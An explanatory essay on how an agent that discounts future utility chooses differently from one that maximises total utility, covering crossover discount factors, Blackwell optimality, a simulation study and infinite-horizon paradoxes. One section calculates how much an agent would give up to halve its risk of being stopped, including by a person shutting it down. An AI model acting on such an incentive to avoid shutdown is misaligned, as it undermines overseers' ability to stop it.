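# How an agent that discounts future utility behaves compared with one that maximises total utility

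## What it means to discount utility, and what it means to maximise the total

In decision theory and economics, an agent usually tries to maximise utility, a number for how much it values an outcome. Most choices have consequences at more than one time, so the agent also needs a rule for comparing utility now with utility later. A discounting agent gives utility less weight the later it comes, while a total maximiser adds up utility from all times with equal weight. Two agents that value the same outcomes equally can therefore act differently.

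An agent might have to choose between 10 units of utility now and 30 units in twenty steps, where a step is any fixed period, such as a day or a move in a game. A total maximiser waits because 30 is more than 10, and it would still wait if the delay were two thousand steps. A discounting agent multiplies utility by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so it values the later option at 30 × δ^20. It waits only if this is more than 10, which requires a δ above about 0.947. A value of δ at which the preferred option changes is called a crossover discount factor. An agent with δ = 0.99 values the later option at about 24.5 and waits, while one with δ = 0.9 values it at about 3.6 and takes the 10 units now.

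Economists often state the same preference as a discount rate ρ, a percentage per period. Then δ = 1/(1 + ρ), or δ = e^(−ρ) if time is continuous. The crossover here corresponds to a rate of about 5.6 per cent per step.

### The two sums

The sequence of utilities that an agent receives, one for each step, is its utility stream: u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. The two agents maximise different sums over it:

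- total: u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + …
- discounted sum: u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

The total is simply the discounted sum with δ set to 1. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, starts from a general formula in which well-being at each time has its own weight, and points out that the weight could be 1 throughout. Patience is therefore a matter of degree. The total maximiser is perfectly patient, and at the other extreme a myopic agent, with δ at or near 0, considers only the next step. (Over an endless future the plain total may be infinite, which is one reason theorists discount at all.)

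Both agents judge a stream of utility only by a weighted sum, so neither values a rising or falling pattern for its own sake. The streams 9, 5, 1 and 5, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 9 each add up to 15, so the total maximiser is indifferent among them. An agent with δ = 0.9 ranks the falling stream first (14.31), then the flat one (13.55), then the rising one (12.79). People often choose differently from both agents. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes an experiment in which most subjects preferred a rising wage to a flat or falling one in an otherwise identical job.

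Agents usually face a series of choices, so theorists compare policies, which are rules that fix what an agent does in each situation. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions move it between states and each step brings a reward, which is the utility of that step alone. The current state contains everything from the past that bears on what comes next. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a diner who eats pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same food twice in a row. The state is last night's meal. A myopic diner compares only tonight's two options, while a more patient one also considers that eating pizza tonight will make pizza less enjoyable tomorrow.

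### Where the model came from

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, both with and without discounting future utility. His main case was undiscounted. It follows the classical utilitarian idea that the good is the expected sum of utilities over time and across generations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* puts it. Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible, but in the second part of the paper he worked out how a constant discount rate ρ would change his results. His example was a rate at which utility today is worth twice the same utility a century later, which is about 0.7 per cent a year.

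The discounted sum became standard through a short article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson wanted to measure utility. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period, and earns interest on whatever is left. If that person maximises discounted utility, the discount rate and the interest rate together determine how the value of an extra pound must change from date to date, and an economist can work out the shape of the utility function from the spending plan. Discounting was a step in this procedure, and Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises discounted utility. He also disavowed any link with welfare.

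So neither man recommended discounting. It later came to be seen as the rational way to treat time, more because of Robert Strotz, who showed in 1955 that an agent with a constant discount rate doesn't change its mind merely because time has passed. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces this change.

### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

Small differences in δ have large effects at long delays. The table gives the weight an agent puts on one unit of future utility, where a unit now has a weight of 1.

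| δ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | 1/(1−δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 2 × 10^(−46) | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 steps |
| 1 (total maximiser) | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

The last column is the effective horizon, roughly the span that holds most of the weight the agent gives to future utility. The weights 1 + δ + δ² + … sum to 1/(1−δ), and the first 1/(1−δ) steps hold a little under two thirds of that sum. The cutoff is a convention. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) calls 1/(1−δ) the "quasi-horizon" and puts the effective horizon where half the weight is used up, which for δ = 0.99 is 69 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves the size of the ignored remainder adjustable, and ignoring the last 1 per cent gives 459 steps for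 the same agent.

None of these is a strict limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter remarks that an agent with δ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, which is reasonable when rewards at different times are of similar size, as they are in his setting, but not when a distant prize is large enough. At δ = 0.95, a unit of utility 100 steps away has a weight of 0.0059, so a prize of 170 units at that distance still outweighs a single unit now. The prize needed grows quickly with distance, and at 200 steps it would have to be about 28,500 units.

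Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) observed this in a simulation, reported in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. Their agent could collect a reward of 4 at every step, or forgo it to follow a repeatable six-step path with a reward of 1,000 at the end. They varied δ from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the smaller reward and finished with a total of 792. At 0.6 and above, it always followed the path and finished with 33,000. At 0.5 its behaviour was inconsistent, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to imprecision in the planning algorithm. An agent with δ = 0.6 has an effective horizon of two and a half steps, but it still pursued the reward six steps away because that reward was 250 times as large.

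### Three discount functions

So far each step of delay has cost the same proportion of utility. That is exponential (or geometric) discounting, and it is one of three common forms:

- exponential: the weight at a delay of n steps is δ^n
- hyperbolic: the weight at a delay of n steps is 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience
- power: the weight at time t is t^(−β), with β above 1, where t counts from a fixed starting point

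Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the discount rate at delay t as κ/(1 + κt). With κ = 0.5, the rate is 50 per cent at the start, about 8 per cent after ten steps and about 1 per cent after a hundred. Economists adopted this form because it fits how people say they value delayed rewards. Frederick and colleagues report that in 1981 Richard Thaler asked subjects what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. This fall in the discount rate may occur mostly over short delays. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and excluded those with horizons of a year or less, the rate no longer fell as the horizon lengthened.

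Under power discounting, the weight given to utility depends on its date rather than its distance from now. If β = 2, an agent at time 10 gives utility ten steps later a quarter of the weight of utility now. At time 100, it gives utility ten steps later 83 per cent of the weight. Hutter shows that the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. He finds some appeal in this because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people of age k seldom plan for much more than the next k years. An exponential discounter's horizon stays the same throughout its life. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from exponential weights to time-consistent sequences that decay even faster, where the horizon also has a fixed upper limit.

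An agent is time-consistent if it still wants, later on, to carry out the plan it made earlier. Agents that use exponential discounting, power discounting or equal weighting are time-consistent, but hyperbolic discounters are not. From here on, "discounting agent" means an exponential discounter unless otherwise stated.

### What resembles discounting

Thaler's subjects answered questions about money, and wanting money early is weak evidence of discounting utility. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility, which philosophers and economists often call pure time preference. Only the discounting agent has this preference, but a total maximiser can easily appear to have it.

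Interest is the clearest case. Suppose the 10 and the 30 in the opening example were pounds, and the agent could lend at 6 per cent per step. After twenty steps, £10 would grow to £32.07, which is more than the £30, so the total maximiser takes the £10 at once. No such market exists for utility itself. Ramsey made this distinction in 1928, noting that someone who can borrow and lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, regardless of how much they discount utility.

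Diminishing returns are easier to miss. An extra pound does less for a rich agent than for a poor one, so an agent that expects to grow richer has reason to value a later pound less, even if it values later utility in full. A formula that goes back to Ramsey separates the two parts. In the version that Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, gives, and with ρ for the rate on utility, it reads

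r = ρ + ηg

where r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as consumption rises. A total maximiser has ρ = 0. With η = 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent it nevertheless discounts consumption at 3 per cent. If consumption is shrinking, g is negative and the same agent values an extra unit later more than one now. Within a fixed budget, diminishing returns and time preference even pull in opposite directions, as Frederick and colleagues note: the former leads an agent to spread its consumption out, the latter to bring it forward. Irving Fisher's analysis of 1930 suggests a way to isolate time preference, which is to look at trade-offs where consumption is equal in both periods.

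Uncertainty also lowers the value of later prizes. If the 30 units have only a three in ten chance of arriving, their expected value is 9, and a total maximiser takes the 10. When the chance of loss is the same at every step, it reduces expected value exactly as exponential discounting would, so a constant risk of being stopped can make a patient agent look impatient. Lattimore and Hutter mention that δ can be read as the chance of surviving each step. Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate on utility as a stand-in for the probability of events, such as human extinction, after which the policy under consideration would make no difference. He accepts that this is not discounting for time as such. Removing the risk distinguishes the two agents, because the total maximiser then waits for the 30 units while an agent with δ = 0.9 still takes the 10.

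Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have argued that an explicit discount is unnecessary, because the environment can already include the risks of delay and any advantage of acting early. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but add that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

A fixed deadline can also produce the same choices as impatience. Consider an agent whose task ends after step 15. It gives full weight to every step up to then and none to later steps, so it takes 10 units now over 30 at step 20. But if the choice is between 10 units now and 11 at step 14, it waits, while an agent with δ = 0.9 would take the 10 because it values the later 11 at only 2.5. Hutter lists the deadline among his discount functions, which is convenient in proofs, but the agent behaves like a total maximiser with a short future. Extending the deadline past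 step 20 would make it wait for the 30.

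## When the two agents choose the same action and when they differ

In many choices, the two agents pick the same option. Between the utility streams (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 3), the total maximiser takes the first, and so does every discounting agent. The second stream gives more utility at the middle step, but its running totals (4, 8, 11) are never ahead of the first stream's (5, 8, 12). The first stream therefore has the higher discounted sum for every discount factor δ, because a discounted sum is a weighted sum of the running totals with no negative weights. The two agents can disagree only when one option's running total is ahead at first and the other's later overtakes it.

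### Finding a crossover

To find the δ at which an agent's preference changes, write down the discounted sum of each option, set the two sums equal and solve for δ. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two circular routes. The printer loop takes five steps and pays 5 at the end, while the mail loop takes ten steps and pays 20. (The paper prints 10 for the larger reward, but its other figures require 20.) In ten steps the agent can go round the printer loop twice or the mail loop once, so it compares

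5δ⁵ + 5δ¹⁰ with 20δ¹⁰

The two loops have equal discounted value when δ⁵ = 1/3, or δ ≈ 0.803. The discounting agent takes the printer loop when δ is below that value, earning an average of 1 per step, and otherwise takes the mail loop when δ is above it, earning 2 per step as the total maximiser does.

### More than one crossover

Making an agent more patient can move it away from the total maximiser's choice. Given the streams (4, 0, 10) and (0, 13, 0), the total maximiser chooses the first, which has a total of 14 rather than 13. The discounted sums are 4 + 10δ² and 13δ, which are equal at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. The discounting agent also chooses the first stream when δ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, but it chooses the second when δ is between those values.

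| δ | Value of (4, 0, 10) | Value of (0, 13, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4 and 10 |
| 0.65 | 8.225 | 8.45 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 4 and 10 |
| 1 (total maximiser) | 14 | 13 | 4 and 10 |

A very impatient agent takes (4, 0, 10) for the immediate 4. A moderately patient agent waits one step for 13 because it discounts the final 10 too heavily to prefer (4, 0, 10). The total maximiser takes (4, 0, 10) because 14 is more than 13. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell the very impatient agent from the total maximiser, and raising an agent's δ from 0.3 to 0.65 would make it stop choosing the same stream as the total maximiser.

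Counting sign changes shows when this can happen. Subtracting one stream from the other gives (4, −13, 10), whose signs change twice. Descartes' rule of signs, a theorem about the roots of polynomials, implies that there cannot be more crossovers than sign changes. If one option is better at first and worse from some step onwards, there is only one sign change and so at most one crossover, and more patience never moves an agent away from the total maximiser's choice.

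There is no general limit on the number of crossovers. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show how to place any even number of them at any chosen values of δ, using only two options. One option pays 1 immediately. The other pays a sequence of rewards and penalties whose discounted sum is a polynomial in δ. They choose the sequence so that this polynomial equals 1 at each crossover. For crossovers at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence is roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21, −2.60. An agent takes the single payment if its δ is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.8, and the sequence otherwise. The switching matters little in this example, because the discounted values of the two options never differ by more than 0.005 between the lowest and highest crossover.

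### Where the optimal policy stops changing

An agent's behaviour may change many times as its δ approaches 1, but it eventually settles in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Blackwell (1962) proved this in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, which treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones. Some policy, called Blackwell-optimal, is optimal for every δ from a certain point up to 1.

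Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. A policy that depends only on the current state assigns one of finitely many actions to each of finitely many states, so there are finitely many such policies, and at every δ one of them is optimal. The value of a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of δ. Across all pairs of policies and all starting states, there are therefore only finitely many values of δ below 1 at which the ranking of two policies can change. Above the largest of these, the ranking stays the same, so a policy that is optimal there remains optimal however close δ comes to 1.

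The same reasoning applies to the whole range of δ. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that this range divides into a finite number of intervals, each with its own optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this as a consequence of Blackwell's theorem.

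A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward per step, the usual substitute for total reward when an endless future makes the total infinite. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) points out that a policy can maximise the average without being Blackwell-optimal, because the average ignores any reward the agent receives in a finite time. Schneckenreither compares a route that gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on with one that gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, but only the first is Blackwell-optimal, because its rewards come sooner.

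Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest δ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 0.8 for the streams (4, 0, 10) and (0, 13, 0), and about 0.803 for the printer and mail loops. The word "every" matters because a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal can tie with one that is. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between 1 immediately, the stream (0, 6, −8) and the stream (0, 8/3, −16/9). Taking 1 immediately is optimal for every δ from 0.5 upwards. At exactly 0.75, however, (0, 8/3, −16/9) is also worth 1, so an agent with that δ might choose it, although it adds up to only 0.89. The Blackwell discount factor in this example is therefore 0.75. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier work often overlooked the difference between some optimal policy being Blackwell-optimal and every optimal policy being so.

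### Why no single discount factor is high enough

The Blackwell discount factor depends on the environment. If an agent can have 1 unit now or 2 units after n steps, the discounting agent waits only when δ is above 2^(−1/n). That threshold is 0.933 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.9931 for 100 and 0.99931 for 1,000. For any δ below 1, a long enough delay makes the discounting agent take the single unit while the total maximiser waits for two.

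Chance can have the same effect in a very small environment. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of examples, including one with ten states, which I restate here with rewards instead of costs. In the starting state, the agent can rest and earn nothing, or lose 1 to attempt a series of nine moves, each of which succeeds with probability 1/10. Any failure sends it back to the start. If all nine moves succeed, it reaches a state where it earns 1 at every step forever. An attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and the final state is worth about 1/ρ to an agent with discount rate ρ, so trying is worthwhile only if ρ is below about one in a billion. An agent with δ = 0.999999 rests forever, while a perfectly patient agent keeps trying until it succeeds.

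A designer can calculate a δ that is certainly high enough from the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the probabilities. For ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and probabilities in tenths, the formula that Grand-Clément and Petrik published in 2023 requires 1 − δ to be about 10^(−553). The bound from Allamigeon and colleagues allows 1 − δ to be about 5 × 10^(−13), and their example shows that no bound for environments of this kind could allow a value much larger than 10^(−9).

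Such values of δ are hard to use because the time that standard algorithms need to find an optimal policy grows with 1/(1−δ). They also make it harder for an agent to learn from experience. Schneckenreither notes that most studies set δ close to 1, for instance at 0.99, which makes the estimated values of good and bad actions large and nearly equal. In his example of the two routes that average 1 per step, the better action in one state is worth 100.502 and the worse one 100.482. A small error in the estimates can reverse the choice, so an agent with a suitable δ may still fail to learn the patient policy.

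Blackwell's theorem also assumes fixed, known probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* considers agents that know only a range for the probabilities and plan for the worst case within it. In some of these problems, no policy is Blackwell-optimal, meaning that for any policy and any δ, another policy is better at some higher δ.

In a game called the Big Match, even an extremely patient discounting agent can earn a much lower long-run average than an agent that maximises that average. At each step the agent either continues and earns p on average, or stops for good. After stopping, it earns either 1 at every step, with probability 1 − p, or nothing ever again. It does not know p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A discounting agent's best worst-case policy is to stop with probability 1 − δ at each step. If p is 1, this agent does well for roughly its effective horizon and then earns nothing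 forever, so its long-run average is 0 whether δ is 0.99 or 0.999999. An agent that tosses a coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or continue forever can expect an average of one half whatever p is.

### An experiment with three discount functions

Lamont and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a working agent switches between policies as the theory predicts. The agent could collect a reward of 4 at each step or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. It knew its environment and did not have to learn it. It chose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that turn out well. It looked ten steps ahead, or seven under power discounting. Each run lasted 200 steps, long enough to collect the large reward 33 times.

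Lamont and colleagues ran the agent with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting. The last column gives the behaviour implied by the stated rewards and the printed formulas.

| Discounting | Observed behaviour | Total reward | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ up to 0.4 | always takes 4 | 792 | takes 4 only if δ is below about 0.36 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | switches between the two | not given | follows the path |
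| Exponential, δ from 0.6 to 1 | always follows the path | 33,000 | follows the path |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1 to 1.8 | always takes 4 | 792 | follows the path |
| Hyperbolic, κ above 1.8, up to 3 | always follows the path | 33,000 | follows the path |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes 4 for about 100 steps, then mixes, then follows the path | 15,412 | follows the path from the start |

The exponential crossover comes from comparing six small rewards with one large one:

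4(1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵) = 1,000δ⁵

The two options are equal in value at δ ≈ 0.36, but the agent switched between 0.4 and 0.6. At δ = 0.4, the path, repeated forever, is worth 10.3 and the small rewards are worth 6.7, so the agent chose the worse option by its own standard when it took the small rewards. Imprecise planning would explain its erratic behaviour at δ = 0.5 if the two options were close in value there, as Lamont and colleagues assume, but on the stated rewards the path is worth nearly four times as much.

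The search may also have undervalued the six-step path if it explored too little, because simulated futures with random actions complete that path only once in 64 tries on average. Another possibility is that the software discounted the large reward by one extra step, which would move the crossover to about 0.44. If the search was responsible, the agent behaved more impatiently than its discount factor implied, and a total maximiser that plans badly could do the same.

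The hyperbolic results probably reflect an error in the software or in the report of it. A larger κ means more impatience, yet the agent became far-sighted as κ rose. According to the formula, it should have followed the path at every value tested. Over a single six-step cycle, κ would have to reach about 48 before the small rewards were worth more. We can therefore learn little about hyperbolic discounting from these values of κ.

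At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take 4 once more and then start on the path, but each time it postponed the start again at the next step. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination, and it is the kind of reversal that hyperbolic discounting can produce. They detected no such reversals under exponential or power discounting.

Under power discounting, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then collected the large reward occasionally, at shorter and shorter intervals, and finally followed the path without interruption. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to the agent's growing effective horizon, which would produce a change in this direction, but earlier. Under the formula, the reward on the sixth action is already worth about 164 at step 1, while six small rewards together are worth less than 10. Something else must therefore have caused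 at least part of the delay, and the most likely cause is again the search.

### When a risk of being stopped has the same effect as impatience

Suppose a total maximiser has a 1 per cent chance of being stopped after each step and gets no utility once it has stopped. It receives the reward planned for step n only if it survives n steps, which has a probability of 0.99^n. Its expected total is therefore

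u₀ + 0.99u₁ + 0.99²u₂ + …

which is the discounted sum for δ = 0.99. If neither agent can affect the risk, a total maximiser in this position ranks all plans exactly as a discounting agent that faces no risk and has δ = 0.99. It can expect to last 100 steps, which is also the discounting agent's effective horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher give the general result, which they take from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Their examples of such risks include engine failure, death and a person shutting down a robot.

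A fixed δ may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the agent's state or actions. The weight on a later reward is then the product of the survival probabilities along the route the agent takes, so a dangerous step reduces the weight of every reward after it. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar form from seven axioms for rational choice. These axioms allow the discount factor to vary with state and action, and even to exceed 1 for a time, provided there is discounting in the long run.

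The two agents choose differently when they can reduce a stopping risk. Suppose each receives 1 unit of utility per step. The total maximiser has a 1 per cent chance of being stopped at each step, while the discounting agent has no stopping risk and a δ of 0.99. Each can give up some utility once, at the start, to halve the 1 per cent risk. Halving it raises the total maximiser's expected total from 100 to 200, so it will give up as much as 100 units. The discounting agent gains nothing from the offer, because its δ describes how it values time, which no safety measure will change.

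An agent that discounts at δ = 0.99 and also faces the 1 per cent risk has an effective discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99 and an expected discounted sum of about 50.3. Halving the risk raises this sum to 66.9, so the agent will give up at most 16.6 units of utility for a measure that is worth 100 to the total maximiser. Impatience therefore reduces how much an agent will give up for its own survival.

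### Extinction risk and the incentive to prevent it

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. It assumes that people do not prefer utility merely because it comes earlier. In each period a person dies with probability m, and humanity becomes extinct with probability M. A selfish person then has a discount factor of (1−M)(1−m). Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line of constant size has a discount factor of 1−M, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction. If m is 2 per cent and M is 0.1 per cent, the selfish person has an effective horizon of about 48 periods and the person who cares about the whole line has one of 1,000.

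Growiec and Prettner conclude from this, paradoxically, that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient and so invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. But lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention, so the exception covers the cases that matter most. Their model keeps M fixed and does not include spending to reduce it, so it supports the conclusion better for ordinary long-term investments than for prevention.

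If humanity receives 1 unit of utility in each period it survives, the expected total is 1/M, and the value of an intervention is the amount it adds to that total.

| Effect of the intervention | Gain if the risk is 1% | Gain if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by half a percentage point | 100 | 16.7 |
| Halves the risk | 100 | 50 |
| Lowers the risk to 0.1% | 900 | 950 |

The paradox holds for the partial measures in the first two rows. When the initial risk is higher, the future they protect is likely to be shorter, so even a total maximiser will give up less for them. The paradox does not hold for a measure that brings the risk down to a given low level, because such a measure is worth slightly more when the initial risk is higher.

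Growiec and Prettner also stress that these choices depend on what people believe about the risk, whatever its true size. A total maximiser that believes nothing can reduce the risk will use up resources as quickly as a discounting agent with the matching δ. If it then learns of a measure that would reduce the risk, it will spend resources on it and plan further ahead, because its short horizon came only from the risk.

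## Whether a total over an endless future can be maximised

If an agent runs forever, the total utility it tries to maximise may be infinite. A stream of 1 unit at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a stream of 2 units at every step. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that standard summation therefore treats the two as equal, although the second is better at every step. Other streams have no total, such as 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, whose running total swings between ever larger positive and negative numbers. An agent cannot choose between streams like these by picking the largest total.

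Discounting usually solves this problem by making the total finite. If utility never exceeds M at any step, the discounted sum is at most M/(1−δ). With δ = 0.99, constant streams of 1 and 2 per step are worth 100 and 200. The sum can still be infinite if utility keeps growing. When utility rises by a fraction g at each step, each term of the discounted sum is (1 + g)δ times the one before, so the sum is finite only if (1 + g)δ is below 1. If utility grows by 5 per cent per step, δ must be below about 0.952. For the stream 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., it must be below 0.5. Under hyperbolic discounting, even a constant stream has an infinite value, because the weights 1/(1 + κn) fall too slowly for their sum to be finite.

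### The waiting problem

A total maximiser may have no best option even when every option has a finite total. Suppose an agent owns an asset that it can consume only once. Consuming it at step n yields 1.05^n units of utility, and never consuming it yields 0. No date is best, because waiting one more step always adds 5 per cent. A total maximiser that compares consuming now with consuming at the next step will always wait and get nothing.

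An agent with discount factor δ values consuming at step n at (1.05δ)^n. If 1.05δ is below 1, it consumes at once. If 1.05δ equals 1 (δ ≈ 0.952), it is indifferent between all dates. If 1.05δ is above 1, it waits forever, as the total maximiser does, so an agent with δ = 0.99 does no better.

Any discounting agent will eventually stop waiting if growth slows enough. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an agent can take 1 unit at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, but can take only once. The proportional gain from waiting shrinks with each step, so an agent with δ = 0.94 takes 16 units at the sixteenth step, while the total maximiser still never takes anything.

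The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about when to drink a wine that gets better forever. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which waiting is unpleasant. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, each as good as a day in Hell is bad. He gets the same offer every evening and always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. If Purgatory is worth 0, a discounting agent with δ = 0.99 would accept 20 times and then take its 40 days in Heaven.

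Putting a limit on utility doesn't remove the problem. Hutter considers an agent that can collect a single reward of (k−1)/k at step k. The reward stays below 1 but rises with every step, so an agent that lives for m steps should collect at step m, and an agent that lives forever never collects. He sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that discounts with δ = 0.99 would collect about 0.9 at step 10 or 11. The forum post *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* attributes the problem to the set of options having no maximum, rather than to the size of the utilities.

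Arntzenius and his co-authors argue that the man in Purgatory is wrong to judge each offer without asking what he will do about later ones. An agent that owns the growing asset should consume now if it knows it will otherwise never consume. Even so, predicting its own choices correctly doesn't give the agent a workable plan. It has reason to consume at step 10 only if it would otherwise keep the asset forever. But in that case, it would also have reason to consume at step 11. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent has no fixed plan that it would both predict and want to follow.

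The agent can avoid waiting forever if it can bind itself in advance to a date for consuming the asset. No date is best, because a later one is always better, but any date is better than never. The agent can do better still by binding itself to a random rule, such as consuming with a probability of 4 per cent at each step. It will then almost surely consume at some point, and its expected utility is infinite because the asset grows slightly faster than the chance of still holding it falls. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a perfectly rational agent can come to ruin if it cannot bind itself.

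### Comparing running totals

Economists who wanted to avoid discounting looked for ways to compare streams without a final total. The best known is the overtaking criterion, which HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* credits to Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, both in 1965, with a refinement by David Gale in 1967. One stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The stream of 2s is therefore better than the stream of 1s. A stream with 1,000 steps of zero utility followed by 2 units per step is also better than the stream of 1s, because its running total is ahead from step 2,001 onwards.

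The criterion amounts to asking what a total maximiser with a deadline would choose, and accepting the answer if it is the same for every deadline late enough. Sometimes there is no such answer. Consider these two streams:

- 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … with running totals 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …
- 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, … with running totals 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …

The first has the larger total after every odd number of steps and the second after every even number, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank them. A discounting agent prefers the first at every δ below 1, though the margin shrinks as δ approaches 1.

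Overtaking gives every step equal weight only in a limited sense. Reordering infinitely many utilities can change how a stream ranks, although reordering finitely many never does. *Infinity in ethics* compares 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a reordering of the other, yet the first has the higher running total from the second step onwards. Delay can also make a stream rank lower. Putting off 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on by one step gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is worse by 1 unit at every step. A total maximiser that uses this criterion therefore has a reason to start early, although it has no preference for early utility as such.

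Ord goes further and gives each stream a value, using the hyperreal numbers, a number system with many different infinite numbers. If 1 unit at every step is worth ω, then 2 units at every step are worth 2ω, and 1 unit at every step except the first is worth ω − 1. The ranking is the same as under overtaking if one counts only comparisons that hold however the hyperreals are constructed. These values let an agent weigh risks. For example, a 50 per cent chance of 3 units per step forever is worth 1.5ω, which is more than the ω from a certain 1 unit per step.

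### Average reward

Another substitute is the long-run average, which is the value that the average of the first t rewards approaches as t grows. Dewanto and Gallagher trace its use in Markov decision processes to Ronald Howard in 1960. The stream of 2s averages 2 and the stream of 1s averages 1, so the agent again prefers the 2s.

Anything gained or lost in a finite time has no effect on the long-run average, so even a thousand empty steps at the start make no difference. If the agent gets 1 unit per step after them, its average is 0.9 after ten thousand steps and 0.999 after a million, and it approaches 1, as it would without the empty steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the general result that an agent can follow any policy for the first k steps and still tie with the best one, provided it can behave optimally afterwards. The agent therefore has no reason, at any step, to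 avoid wasting another thousand. In the waiting problem it is indifferent between all dates, and even between consuming and never consuming, because a single finite amount adds nothing to the average.

An agent that maximises average utility can give no weight to an infinite gain if the gain comes slowly enough. Ord describes a stream with 1 unit at each step whose number is a square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 at every other step. Its total is infinite, but its average per step approaches 0, so the agent is indifferent between this stream and nothing.

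Arthur Veinott proposed a series of finer tests in 1969. The agent first compares the policies' average rewards. Among policies that tie, it compares the finite gains and losses along the way, and so on until only Blackwell-optimal policies remain. Under these tests, a thousand steps without reward count against a policy again. The tests don't help when there is no long-run average. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent gets one reward of 1, two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, and its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

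### A finite limit

The total can be maximised if something in the problem keeps it finite and allows the agent to reach the best option. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a goal that the agent can reach with certainty. If each step subtracts 1 unit from the total until the agent reaches the goal, the total maximiser takes the shortest route.

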